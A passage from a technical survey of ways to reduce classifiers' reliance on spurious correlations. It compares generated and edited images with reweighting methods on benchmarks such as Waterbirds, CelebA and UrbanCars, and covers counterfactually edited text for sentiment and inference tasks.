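The two approaches can also work together. When Basu and colleagues followed training on the generated images with GroupDRO, worst-group accuracy under the stronger bias rose from 23.5% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 27.2% to 64.4% on CelebA. Retraining only the last layer still did better on both datasets.

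Another experiment shows how much the size of a balanced real set matters. After training on the generated images, Basu and colleagues retrained the whole network on an equal number of real images from each group, instead of retraining the last layer on all the real images. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.8%, about the same as GroupDRO reached without generated images. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, the change made almost no difference (87.8% and 87.7%).

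### The scores side by side

The table compares worst-group accuracy on the three datasets that these papers use most. Where papers report different figures for a method, it gives the lowest and highest. It leaves out Luo and colleagues' simplified DFR. MaskTune and DISC need neither group labels nor a generator. MaskTune hides the regions that a trained network relies on most and continues training it on what remains. DISC looks for visual concepts whose usefulness varies across the data and reduces their influence by blending images.

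| Method | Group labels | Generated images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | No | 63.7–74.9% | 41.7–47.8% | 61.3–67.0% |
| MaskTune | None | No | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| DISC | None | No | 88.7% | not reported | 73.5% |
| SAGE | None | Yes | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| DFR | Held-out images | No | 90.7–92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | Held-out images | No, recombined | 92.3–92.4% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
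| DDB | Held-out images | Yes | 88.4–93.0% | 85.8% | 78.2–81.2% |
| GroupDRO | Training and held-out images | No | 82.2–91.6% | 88.9% | 66.0–67.1% |
| Yadav and colleagues' method | Training and held-out images | Yes | 92.5% | not reported | 81.7% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | Training images | Yes | 88.1% | 84.1% | not reported |

Small differences in worst-group accuracy mean little because the worst groups are small. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of about 1 point at 92% accuracy. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, and the standard error is about 2.5 points. The MetaShift test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, and the standard error is 2.5 to 3 points.

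When group labels and enough real minority images are available, generation has no clear advantage. The best generative score on Waterbirds is 93.0%, against 92.9% for DFR. On CelebA, both GroupDRO and DFR score at least 2.5 points higher than every generative method.

Without group labels, SAGE beats MaskTune by 7.7 points on CelebA and DISC by 5.6 points on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, its lead over DISC is only 0.8 points. SAGE also scores within about 3 points of DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA, so it removes the need for group labels with a modest loss of accuracy.

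MetaShift is the only dataset in the table where generation clearly beats reweighting. In the training images, cats appear only with beds and sofas, and dogs only with benches and bikes. In the test images, both appear with shelves. No training image breaks the correlation, so GroupDRO does little or no better than ordinary training. DFR does better because it retrains on validation images, which also show shelves, but the validation set has only 34 cats, so DFR has only 68 images to retrain on. SAGE scores 6.3 points higher than DFR, and Yadav and colleagues' method scores 8.9 points higher.

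Much of that lead doesn't require a generator, though. Decompose-and-Compose reaches 78.3% by cutting up and recombining existing photographs. The generative methods score between 78.2% and 81.7%, so they beat recombination by at most 3.4 points, which is not much more than the standard error.

The NICO++ results show that a small balanced set of real images can be enough to match generated ones. Yadav and colleagues trained networks to tell foxes from wolves and tested them on photographs taken in autumn or dim light, neither of which occurred in training. Their method reached 87.4% and DFR 87.3%, both with spreads of almost 4 points, while GroupDRO reached 76.1%. The smallest validation group had 20 images, so a balanced set for DFR would contain only 80. But those images came from the same settings as the test, whereas Yadav and colleagues kept autumn and dim light out of their prompts.

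### Several spurious features at once

Reweighting by group becomes harder when a dataset has several spurious features. Two classes and k binary features make 2^(k+1) groups, so three features make 16. Suppose each feature independently matches the label in 95% of 4,795 images. On average, about 240 images then break the correlation for any one feature, 12 break it for two given features at once, and fewer than one breaks it for all three.

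Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, claim that counterfactual knowledge distillation, their method, avoids this problem. It is a forerunner of the procedure used with the disentangled diffusion autoencoders, in which a teacher picks out the edits that fooled the classifier without changing the deciding feature. Nobody has to name the spurious features or divide the images into groups.

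The method also includes a stopping rule, which is useful when the validation images share the training set's bias. After each round, the teacher judges edits of validation images. The best round is the one with the largest share of edits that changed the deciding feature, because the classifier then relies on that feature.

The paper reports average group accuracy, so its results don't fit in the table above. For the first four datasets, each method had 1,000 training images, of which about 20 broke the correlation. RR-ClArC, another competing method, makes the network less sensitive to a spurious feature that someone has already identified.

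| Dataset | Uncorrected network | DFR | GroupDRO | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 53.0% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | 72.7% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour slides | 55.3% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

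In "Smiling", the spurious feature is a copyright tag that Bender and colleagues pasted onto portraits. The follicle images come from real toxicity tests on rats. Their label depends on the layers of cells around an egg cell, but follicles with more layers also tend to be larger, so a network can use size instead. In 272 of the 1,507 images, this pattern doesn't hold, and the edits still beat GroupDRO by 4.7 points. Generation can therefore help even when the minority groups aren't tiny, at least on average over the groups.

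The competing methods had perfect group labels, but the editing method again relied on a teacher, usually a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone with such data could train the classifier on it directly or use it for DFR, but the paper doesn't compare the method with either option. A human teacher also improved the network on the squares, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

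The generator and the starting network both affect the result. On the tumour slides, three older editing methods left accuracy at 48% to 55%, no better than the uncorrected network's. When Bender and colleagues started from UNI, a large network pretrained for pathology, the advantage over DFR shrank from 6.8 points to about 2.

None of these experiments varies the number of spurious features, so they don't test the argument about several features at once. That argument also assumes that reweighting needs images in every group. If a classifier adds up separate evidence from each feature, balancing each feature against the label separately may be enough. The three-feature example has about 240 images for each of those corrections, even though its rarest groups are empty.

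## How generated counterfactuals fail

Yazdan Parast and colleagues used a filter that checks edited images one at a time. Such a filter can detect a missing bird but not faults that appear only across the whole training set, such as a faint mark that all the edited images share.

### Edits that change more than the requested factor

A generator trained on biased images can reproduce their correlations, changing several attributes when a user asks it to change only one. Rasal and colleagues used their diffusion model to edit portraits from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, and found that changing whether a person was smiling sometimes also removed hair or glasses. The model received attributes such as "smiling" as yes-or-no values, so vague wording can't explain the extra changes.

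To correct this, they gave the model four more attributes (male, wearing lipstick, bald and wearing a hat) and held them fixed during the edit. The model can then link missing hair to "bald" instead of to the smile. This works only for labelled attributes.

The strength of the edit matters as well. Many diffusion models predict the noise twice at each step, once with the requested attributes c and once without any (∅), and combine the two predictions:

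ε(∅) + ω [ε(c) − ε(∅)].

Setting the guidance scale ω above 1 exaggerates the effect of the request. The table shows the results when Rasal and colleagues added or removed glasses. The F1 score measures whether the requested change is present, and the distance measures how much the whole face differs from the model's reconstruction of the original. The "semantic" version uses an extra network to summarize the high-level content of the face and keeps this summary fixed throughout the edit.

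| Guidance | F1, basic version | Distance, basic version | F1, semantic version | Distance, semantic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 0.119 | 93.3% | 0.077 |
| ω = 2 | 99.1% | 0.171 | 96.9% | 0.096 |
| ω = 3 | 99.3% | 0.197 | 97.7% | 0.107 |

Semantic abduction reduces the unwanted change by 35% to 46% but lowers F1 by up to 2 points. The trade-off remains, because stronger guidance still changes the rest of the face.

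Guidance can also pull an image back towards the common combinations. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, trained small diffusion models on artificial data and then requested combinations that hardly ever occurred in training. They measured the distance between the generated and the true distributions (medians, lower is better):

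| Model | Clusters | Spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 4.79 |
| With guidance, ω = 2 | 1.56 | 4.08 |
| Trained from scratch with weights | 0.70 | 3.77 |
| Ordinary, then corrected by fine-tuning | 0.72 | 3.66 |

Guidance doubled the error on the clusters but reduced it on the spiral, so its effect depends on the data.

The correction gives each training example the weight w = p(label) / p(label | other attribute). Fine-tuning then aims for the target

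ε_old + ηw(ε − ε_old),

where ε_old is the existing model's prediction, ε the true noise and η a step size. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove that the expected error falls as long as ηw stays below 2. They set η to 1 and therefore cut off all weights at 1.9. A waterbird on land in Waterbirds would need a weight of about 15, so the cut-off would leave about an eighth of it. The method is reweighting applied to the generator, and it learns from the same few rare images. Sakurai and Yamanishi also tried it on law-school records and on numerical representations of text, but not on images.

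Large text-to-image models have the same weakness. Basu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion often generates water even when the prompt asks for a waterbird on land. Very specific prompts, such as a flamingo on pavement, can help, but the researchers warn that someone who doesn't know the subject may get irrelevant images this way.

### Edits that change too little

Methods that carefully protect the object can fail to change the background. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used a segmentation model to find the region to change, a text-guided inpainting model to repaint it, and a vision-language model to accept or reject the result. At most 0.3% of the edits damaged the object, as measured against the true masks, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. If 95% of the originals have a matching background and edits succeed equally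 often in every group, 56% to 82% of the images have a matching background after editing.

The cost shows in worst-group accuracy. The exact edits in the table swap the layers from which the benchmark's images were assembled.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| Waterbirds with added watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |
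| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 80.5% | 86.9% |

Generated edits perform worse than both reweighting methods on all three datasets, and exact edits perform better than both. Exact edits have an advantage because they imitate how the test images were constructed. Even so, the gap of 14 to 22 points between the two kinds of edit shows how much performance depends on whether the edit really changes the background.

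### Damaged objects and wrong labels

The 0.3% rate depends on the segmentation model protecting the object. Alavi also trained a network to generate its own edits, using CLIP to check that the class was still recognizable. The network painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of these images. CLIP may have recognized the class from what was left of the image, including the background, in which case it relied on the background just like the classifier it was supposed to help.

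To measure the harm, Alavi trained a classifier on Waterbirds images with two spurious features, the background and a watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. The edits randomized only the background, but Alavi deliberately added errors to some of them by swapping the bird for one from the other class without changing the label. When 5% of the edits had this error, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

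A calculation with odds shows why a few wrong edits do so much damage. At a 5% error rate, the bird matches the label in 95% of images, which favours the right answer by 19 to 1. The watermark matches in 90%, or 9 to 1, and 79% of all images show landbirds, which adds odds of almost 4 to 1 for "landbird". For a waterbird with a landbird's watermark, the watermark and class proportions together favour "landbird" by about 34 to 1, which outweighs the evidence from the bird. The bird outweighs them only if fewer than 3% of the edits are wrong, or fewer than 21% if the edits also randomize the watermark. These limits roughly match the points at which accuracy collapsed in the experiment, but Alavi added the class proportions to the formula only after a first prediction of 10% and 50% had proved too optimistic.

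Wrong edits do more harm when training also penalizes differences between an image and its edited version, as the earlier linear example suggested. When 10% of the edits were wrong, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

Alavi's remedy is to audit a random sample of each type of edit and drop any type that fails too often. In one experiment, one candidate edit always swapped the bird, and it failed the audit because all 50 inspected images were bad. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

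### Traces of generation

Generated images can be flawless one by one and still introduce a new shortcut. Suppose someone fills up the two minority groups of Waterbirds with generated images until each is as large as the majority group of the same class:

| Group | Real images | Generated images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3,314 | 3,498 |
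| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1,001 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0 | 1,057 |

Half of each kind of bird now has a water background, so the background alone gives no information about the label. But every generated image with water shows a landbird, and every generated image with land shows a waterbird. A network that can spot generated images, for instance by faint patterns in the pixels, can follow the old rule for real images and the reverse rule for generated ones. It will be right on 97% of the training set and will still fail on real waterbirds on land. (If someone fills only one group, looking generated is enough on its own to give away the label.)

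*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that no choice of added images can make the label independent of background and source (real or generated) taken together, because the label and background remain correlated among the real images. The proof assumes that the real images stay in the training set. AutoBackSwap avoids the problem by training only on edited images.

Their own remedy is to train the network first on images from Stable Diffusion, which generates the same number for every group, and then on the real images. They tested this on SpuCo Animals, which contains dogs and birds with typical backgrounds, and varied the share of majority images from 95% to 99.9%. The table gives average worst-group accuracy.

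| Training | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | not reported |
| Generated images only | 51.2% | not reported |
| Together, with every group filled to the same size | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Together, with a balanced generated set added | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Real images first, then generated | 59.6% | not reported |
| Generated images first, then real | 72.6% | 89.2% |

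The fourth row is consistent with the network learning separate rules for generated and real images, since it did well on generated minority images and badly on real ones. But keeping the two sources apart can't be the whole explanation, because training on real images first also keeps them apart and did no better than mixing them with all groups filled. Finishing training on the kind of image used in the test seems to matter as much.

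Some of the benefit of generated images comes from having more training data, not from balancing it. Worst-group accuracy at detecting smiles in CelebA-HQ portraits was 58.9% without generated images, 69.6% after pretraining on generated images with the original correlation, and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced ones. Accuracy was only 77.6% when the prompts didn't name the person's sex, probably because Stable Diffusion has its own imbalance between men and women.

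Pretraining on generated images, then training normally on real ones, reached 70.3% averaged over three datasets and all strengths of bias. Using GroupDRO or resampling in the second stage added about 3 points. Compared with using the same methods on real images alone, pretraining added 13 points to each of those two and 4 points to DFR, which already learns from a balanced set of real images.

The second stage can bring the old shortcut back, since the whole network trains on biased images again, as Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge. Basu and colleagues criticize the method for needing extensive tuning as a result, so they retrain only the last layer, which gave better results.

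### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Waterbirds has a single planted shortcut, but ordinary photographs often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study images with more than one. Each image shows a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, pasted onto a street or country scene. The classifier must distinguish city cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). The background and the second object each independently match the type of car in 95% of training images.

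*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports a training set of 8,000 images. The background and the object therefore both match in 7,220 images, only the background is wrong in 380, only the object is wrong in another 380, and both are wrong in 20.

The table shows accuracy, recalculated from the gaps Li and colleagues report. The first column of results weights the groups by their share of the training set.

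| Training | Labels used | All images | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | None | 96.8% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 77.4% |
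| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

GroupDRO's accuracy falls by 17 points on cars with unusual objects when it corrects only for the background, and by 18 points on cars on unusual backgrounds when it corrects only for the object. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, a game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

The evidence of such a trade-off is much weaker for edited images. Chang and colleagues' edits lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds by only 1.5 points and raised accuracy on the hardest images by 49. Li and colleagues studied a Chinese watermark that appears on many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons. Adding the watermark to test photographs of cartons raised accuracy by 36 points for a network trained with swapped backgrounds and by 30 points for the ordinary network. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class,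 so the difference is three photographs.

Alavi explains the effect without assuming that the network comes to rely more on the remaining shortcut. Suppose the network adds up 2 points for the car, 4 for the background and 3 for the object, each positive if it supports the right answer and negative otherwise. With an unusual object, the score is 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, so the network answers correctly. If edits teach it to ignore the background, the score becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The object counted for 3 points all along, but the background's 4 points had outweighed them. When the background and object are both unusual, the score rises from −5 to −1, which still gives a wrong answer. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups.

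Photographic composites of birds with watermarks followed the same pattern. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on images with the wrong watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The losses can be much larger when many shortcuts remain. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

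Edits for different shortcuts can interfere with each other, which complicates the obvious remedy of editing all the known ones. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate last layer for each type of edit on top of shared features. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a test image shows and weights the outputs accordingly. The method needs no group labels, but someone has to name every shortcut and supply an edit for it. On UrbanCars, the edits swap pasted image layers just as the test images do, which probably inflates the result.

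### Features that nobody thought to edit

The carton watermark had gone unnoticed in one of the most studied datasets in the field. None of the validation photographs of cartons has it, so ordinary testing showed only that accuracy on cartons was low (48%, against 76% overall). Li and colleagues found the cause from maps of the image regions a network used. When they added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP had the same weakness, presumably because its much larger training set also contains watermarked cartons.

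Alavi's method, MD-PEEL, tries to find such features automatically. It compares the captions of images on which the classifier is wrong or unsure with the captions of images the classifier labels confidently. A language model turns the differences into a list of suspected shortcuts. MD-PEEL then edits images to add or remove each suspected feature, and counts it as a shortcut if the classifier's score changes more than it does under harmless edits.

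The method found the background on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars and sex on CelebA. On Waterbirds with watermarks, one run found the watermark only after edits had addressed the background, so a single search isn't enough. The method succeeded on four of five datasets under a lenient scoring rule and on two under a strict one, both set in advance.

Caption-based shortcut detection can find only what the captioning model mentions, so it is more likely to find backgrounds and objects than slight differences in lighting or image compression. It also needs images on which the classifier performs poorly, because a shortcut that works on every available image leaves little to compare. Alavi notes that no method can, in general, identify shortcuts from the data alone, because different causal explanations can fit the same data.

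A classifier's shortcuts can also hide one another. In the test with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the classifier's answer, because the other seven still supported the original answer. A search that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the classifier's score found all eight.

A method can find a feature but fail to produce a usable edit for it. On CelebA, the audit in one run rejected the edits that changed a person's sex, and the other two runs kept no edits. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from ordinary training.

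### Checks before training

Separate predictors for all labelled attributes can reveal unrequested changes if they include attributes the edit should leave unchanged, such as glasses when editing a smile. Checking only that the image stayed similar would give high scores to edits that do nothing. When Rasal and colleagues compared methods on handwritten digits, Sanchez and Tsaftaris's method best restored the original after an edit was made and then reversed, but only 17% of its edits showed the requested digit.

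To detect remains of the old background, a researcher can train a classifier to guess it from the edited image. The researcher has to test waterbirds and landbirds separately, because otherwise the classifier could reach 95% on the Waterbirds dataset just by recognizing the bird. With both old backgrounds weighted equally, the classifier scores 50% within each group if the edits removed the old background completely. A higher score shows that part of it remains.

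To check the labels, people can name the object in a sample of edited images without seeing the intended answer. If they find no errors in n images, the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For 50 images, that limit is 5.8%, which is too high for the example with the remaining watermark. Getting it below 3% takes 99 images with no errors.

A classifier trained to separate edited from real images can show whether edits leave a recognizable trace, though a different network may detect a trace that it misses. A trace does no harm if edited images are equally common in every combination of label and background, so the next step is to count the real and edited images in each combination, as in the table of real and generated birds.

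The ordinary network can also help predict which groups will lose accuracy when training removes a shortcut. For each validation image, the researcher measures how much the shortcut contributes to the right answer's score and subtracts that amount from the score. Images whose score falls below zero are likely to become errors. In Alavi's tests on cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, these predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes in accuracy.

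Tests for suspected shortcuts need a placebo, which is an edit of the same kind that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one forest with another. When Alavi instead used mirrored, cropped and recoloured images as the comparison, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits as shortcuts. It flagged none when placebos were the comparison, but Alavi introduced them only after seeing the false alarms.

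## Evidence from counterfactually edited text

An image generator may leave part of the old background in place or damage the object. With text, a person can change an example's label by rewriting a few words and leaving the rest exactly as it was. Experiments on text therefore show which problems remain when the edits are good. Nearly all of the edits in these experiments change the label.

### Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by hand

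Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and three stars to eight. The dataset has 2,440 pairs of original and rewritten reviews, with 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

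In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so each word appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review. This removes the correlation without anyone having to identify genre as a spurious feature.

The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies, and BERT is a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text.

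| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, rewritten tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 rewritten | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

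Training only on rewritten reviews is no better than training only on originals, because the rewrites contain the opposite correlation, with horror reviews usually positive. Training on both versions works best. Compared with training on the same number of originals, it raises accuracy on rewritten reviews by 33 points for the SVM and 9 for BERT, and lowers accuracy on originals by less than 2 points.

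The rewritten test reviews come from the same pool of workers as the rewritten training reviews, so they favour this method much as Waterbirds favours pasting. Reviews and posts from other websites are a fairer test. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, report these results for test sets with equally many positive and negative texts:

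| Test texts | SVM, 3,414 originals | SVM, both versions | BERT, 3,414 originals | BERT, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Twitter | 63.1% | 66.8% | 72.6% | 82.8% |
| Yelp | 81.9% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.6% |

The edits help on all three websites, but the SVM's gain is now 4 to 5 points instead of 33.

The 2019 study also covered *natural language inference*, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from SNLI, a dataset based on photograph captions. For each of 1,666 training pairs, workers wrote two new premises and two new hypotheses, one for each of the other labels, producing 6,664 edited pairs. The study's two datasets together cost $10,778.

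SNLI contains a strong shortcut. A network that saw only the hypotheses, and so could not possibly compare the two sentences, still reached 69.0% accuracy. Trained on the original pairs together with the edited ones, it reached 44.0%, because the same hypothesis now appeared with all three labels. BERT, which saw both sentences, had these accuracies:

| Training pairs | Original tests | Rewritten premises | Rewritten hypotheses |
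|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on sixty times as many unedited pairs beat training on the edited pairs on two of the three tests. The edited pairs kept a clear lead only on the test with rewritten premises, where the hypothesis alone is almost useless for predicting the label.

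### Noise in edited and unedited words

If people edit the words that determine the label, those words should also be the ones that stay informative on other websites. To test this, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the original training reviews with random ones. They replaced either the words that the workers had edited or all the others, then measured the change in accuracy:

| Classifier and test | Edited words replaced | All other words replaced |
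|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | −11 points | −10 points |
| SVM, Yelp | −28.7 points | +1.5 points |
| BERT, film reviews | −18.4 points | −16.1 points |
| BERT, Yelp | −31.4 points | −13.6 points |

On film reviews, the two kinds of noise reduced performance by similar amounts. On Yelp, replacing the edited words with random ones hurt performance far more than replacing the unedited words, even though there are fewer edited words. The SVM improved slightly when the unedited words were replaced, which suggests that much of what it had learned from them applied only to films. BERT still lost 13.6 points, so either some of the unedited words are not spurious, or the random words made the reviews too unlike normal text.

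The pattern disappeared when the researchers selected the words using a network's attention or gradients instead of the workers' edits. For inference pairs, noise in the marked words lowered accuracy on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, from 75.6% to 53.3%, while noise in the other words lowered it to 70.8%. This comparison is less fair because it used only pairs with at least ten marked words, and in many of these pairs most of the words were marked.

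Kaushik and colleagues also tried four automatic methods, published between 2017 and 2020, for reversing a review's sentiment. BERT trained on the original reviews and automatic edits scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of unedited reviews. On Twitter, edits from two of the methods led to scores almost 7 points higher than unedited reviews did, but none of the methods matched the human edits.

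### Editing compared with collecting more text

Even careful human edits don't always help more than the same amount of ordinary data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 inference pairs and on five random samples of 8,300 unedited pairs. On MNLI, models trained on the edited set did no better than those trained on the unedited samples. They did do better than models trained on only the set's 1,700 original pairs, so the edits helped as extra data, but no more than new examples did.

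One reason may be that the edited text is more repetitive. Each edit copies most of an existing sentence, so the edited set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an unedited set of the same size.

Whether editing is worthwhile then depends on its price. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers edit yes-or-no questions about short passages, usually to reverse the answer. They expanded 4,000 questions to 17,000 and compared training sets of equal cost. If a new question costs 1 and an edit costs r, then C groups, each with one original and c − 1 edits, cost

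b = (1 + (c − 1)r) · C.

A budget that covers 1,500 new questions could instead be spent on groups of four, each with one original question and three edits. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, each group costs as much as two new questions, and the budget buys 3,000 questions instead of 1,500. If edits and new questions cost the same, it buys 1,500 questions either way, but the edited set is based on only 375 originals.

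Editing gave better results when r was at most about 0.6. When r was one third, editing gained about 10 points on questions edited by experts and 5 points on unedited questions from another dataset. At equal cost, the two approaches performed about equally well on two of the three test sets. This agrees with the result of Huang and colleagues, who also compared equal numbers of examples.

The estimate that an edit costs a third as much as a new question may be too optimistic. It compares the actual price of an edit, $0.20, with an assumed price of $0.60 for a new question, but Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing takes about as long as writing. Khashabi and colleagues' workers also kept editing until a trained model had low confidence in its answer. Some of the benefit may come from the difficulty of these questions, and workers could also write difficult questions from scratch.

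### When the edits cover too few features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why good edits can still fail. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis says that two children are eating. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis produces a contradiction, but so does changing "two" to "three". If workers change only verbs, "two" appears equally often with both labels, and a classifier learns to ignore it. Joshi and He call features that reliably determine the label *robust*. Edits that leave a robust feature unchanged make it look as irrelevant as a spurious one.

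They show this in a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a fixed mean plus random noise with variance 1. The vectors μᵣ and μₛ contain the means of the robust and spurious features, and both have length 1. A least-squares fit to unedited data gives the weights

w = (μᵣ, μₛ)/3,

so it relies equally on both kinds of feature. If the edits move every robust feature to the other class's mean, the spurious features no longer correlate with the label, and the fit gives the ideal weights (μᵣ, 0)/2. Now suppose the edits move only some of the robust features, with means μ₁, and let p = ‖μ₁‖² be their share of the total strength. The fit then gives (μ₁, 0, 0)/(1 + p), with no weight on the remaining robust features.

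Joshi and He measure the average squared difference from the ideal predictor on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. It is 1/6 without edits. With incomplete edits it is

(1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is larger than 1/6 whenever p is below 1/2. (Joshi and He give 0.767 as the threshold, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features in the test data.)

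The table applies this to four equally strong robust features and also gives each predictor's accuracy. In the last column, the spurious features point to the wrong label, as they do in a minority group.

| Robust features edited | Squared error | Accuracy, spurious features unrelated to label | Accuracy, spurious features reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 76% | 50% |
| One of four | 0.30 | 69% | 69% |
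| Two of four | 0.17 | 76% | 76% |
| Three of four | 0.07 | 81% | 81% |
| All four | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Editing a single feature lowers accuracy by 7 points in the setting that Joshi and He analyse but raises it by 19 points when the correlation is reversed. Incomplete edits can therefore make a classifier less accurate on typical new data while reducing its worst-group error.

Their experiments fit the theory. They sorted the edits of inference pairs by type and trained RoBERTa either on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, or on 1,400 unedited pairs. Each column of the table shows test results for one type of edit.

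| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced words or insertions helped with the same type of edit and hurt with the other types shown. Training on replaced phrases did better, probably because this category includes many kinds of change. The negation test has only 80 examples, so its figures are the least certain.

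Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit in a training set fixed at 1,400 pairs. Adding more pairs without new types was less useful. Beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data did better than edited data. The harm from edited data mostly disappeared when edits made up only 10% of a set of 7,000 pairs. In that setting, training with a single type of edit gave an average accuracy of 73% across all types of edit, compared with 71.4% for training without edits.

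Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In SNLI, hypotheses with words such as "no" and "not" are mostly contradictions. Adding such a word is an easy way to turn another hypothesis into a contradiction, and "no" is among the words that Kaushik and colleagues' workers inserted most often for this purpose. The edited dataset links negation to contradiction more strongly than the original. Joshi and He tested classifiers on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, which correspond to a minority group. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training on the edited set. Huang and colleagues also found that training with edited data gave worse results on a negation test, even compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone.

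### Edits written by language models

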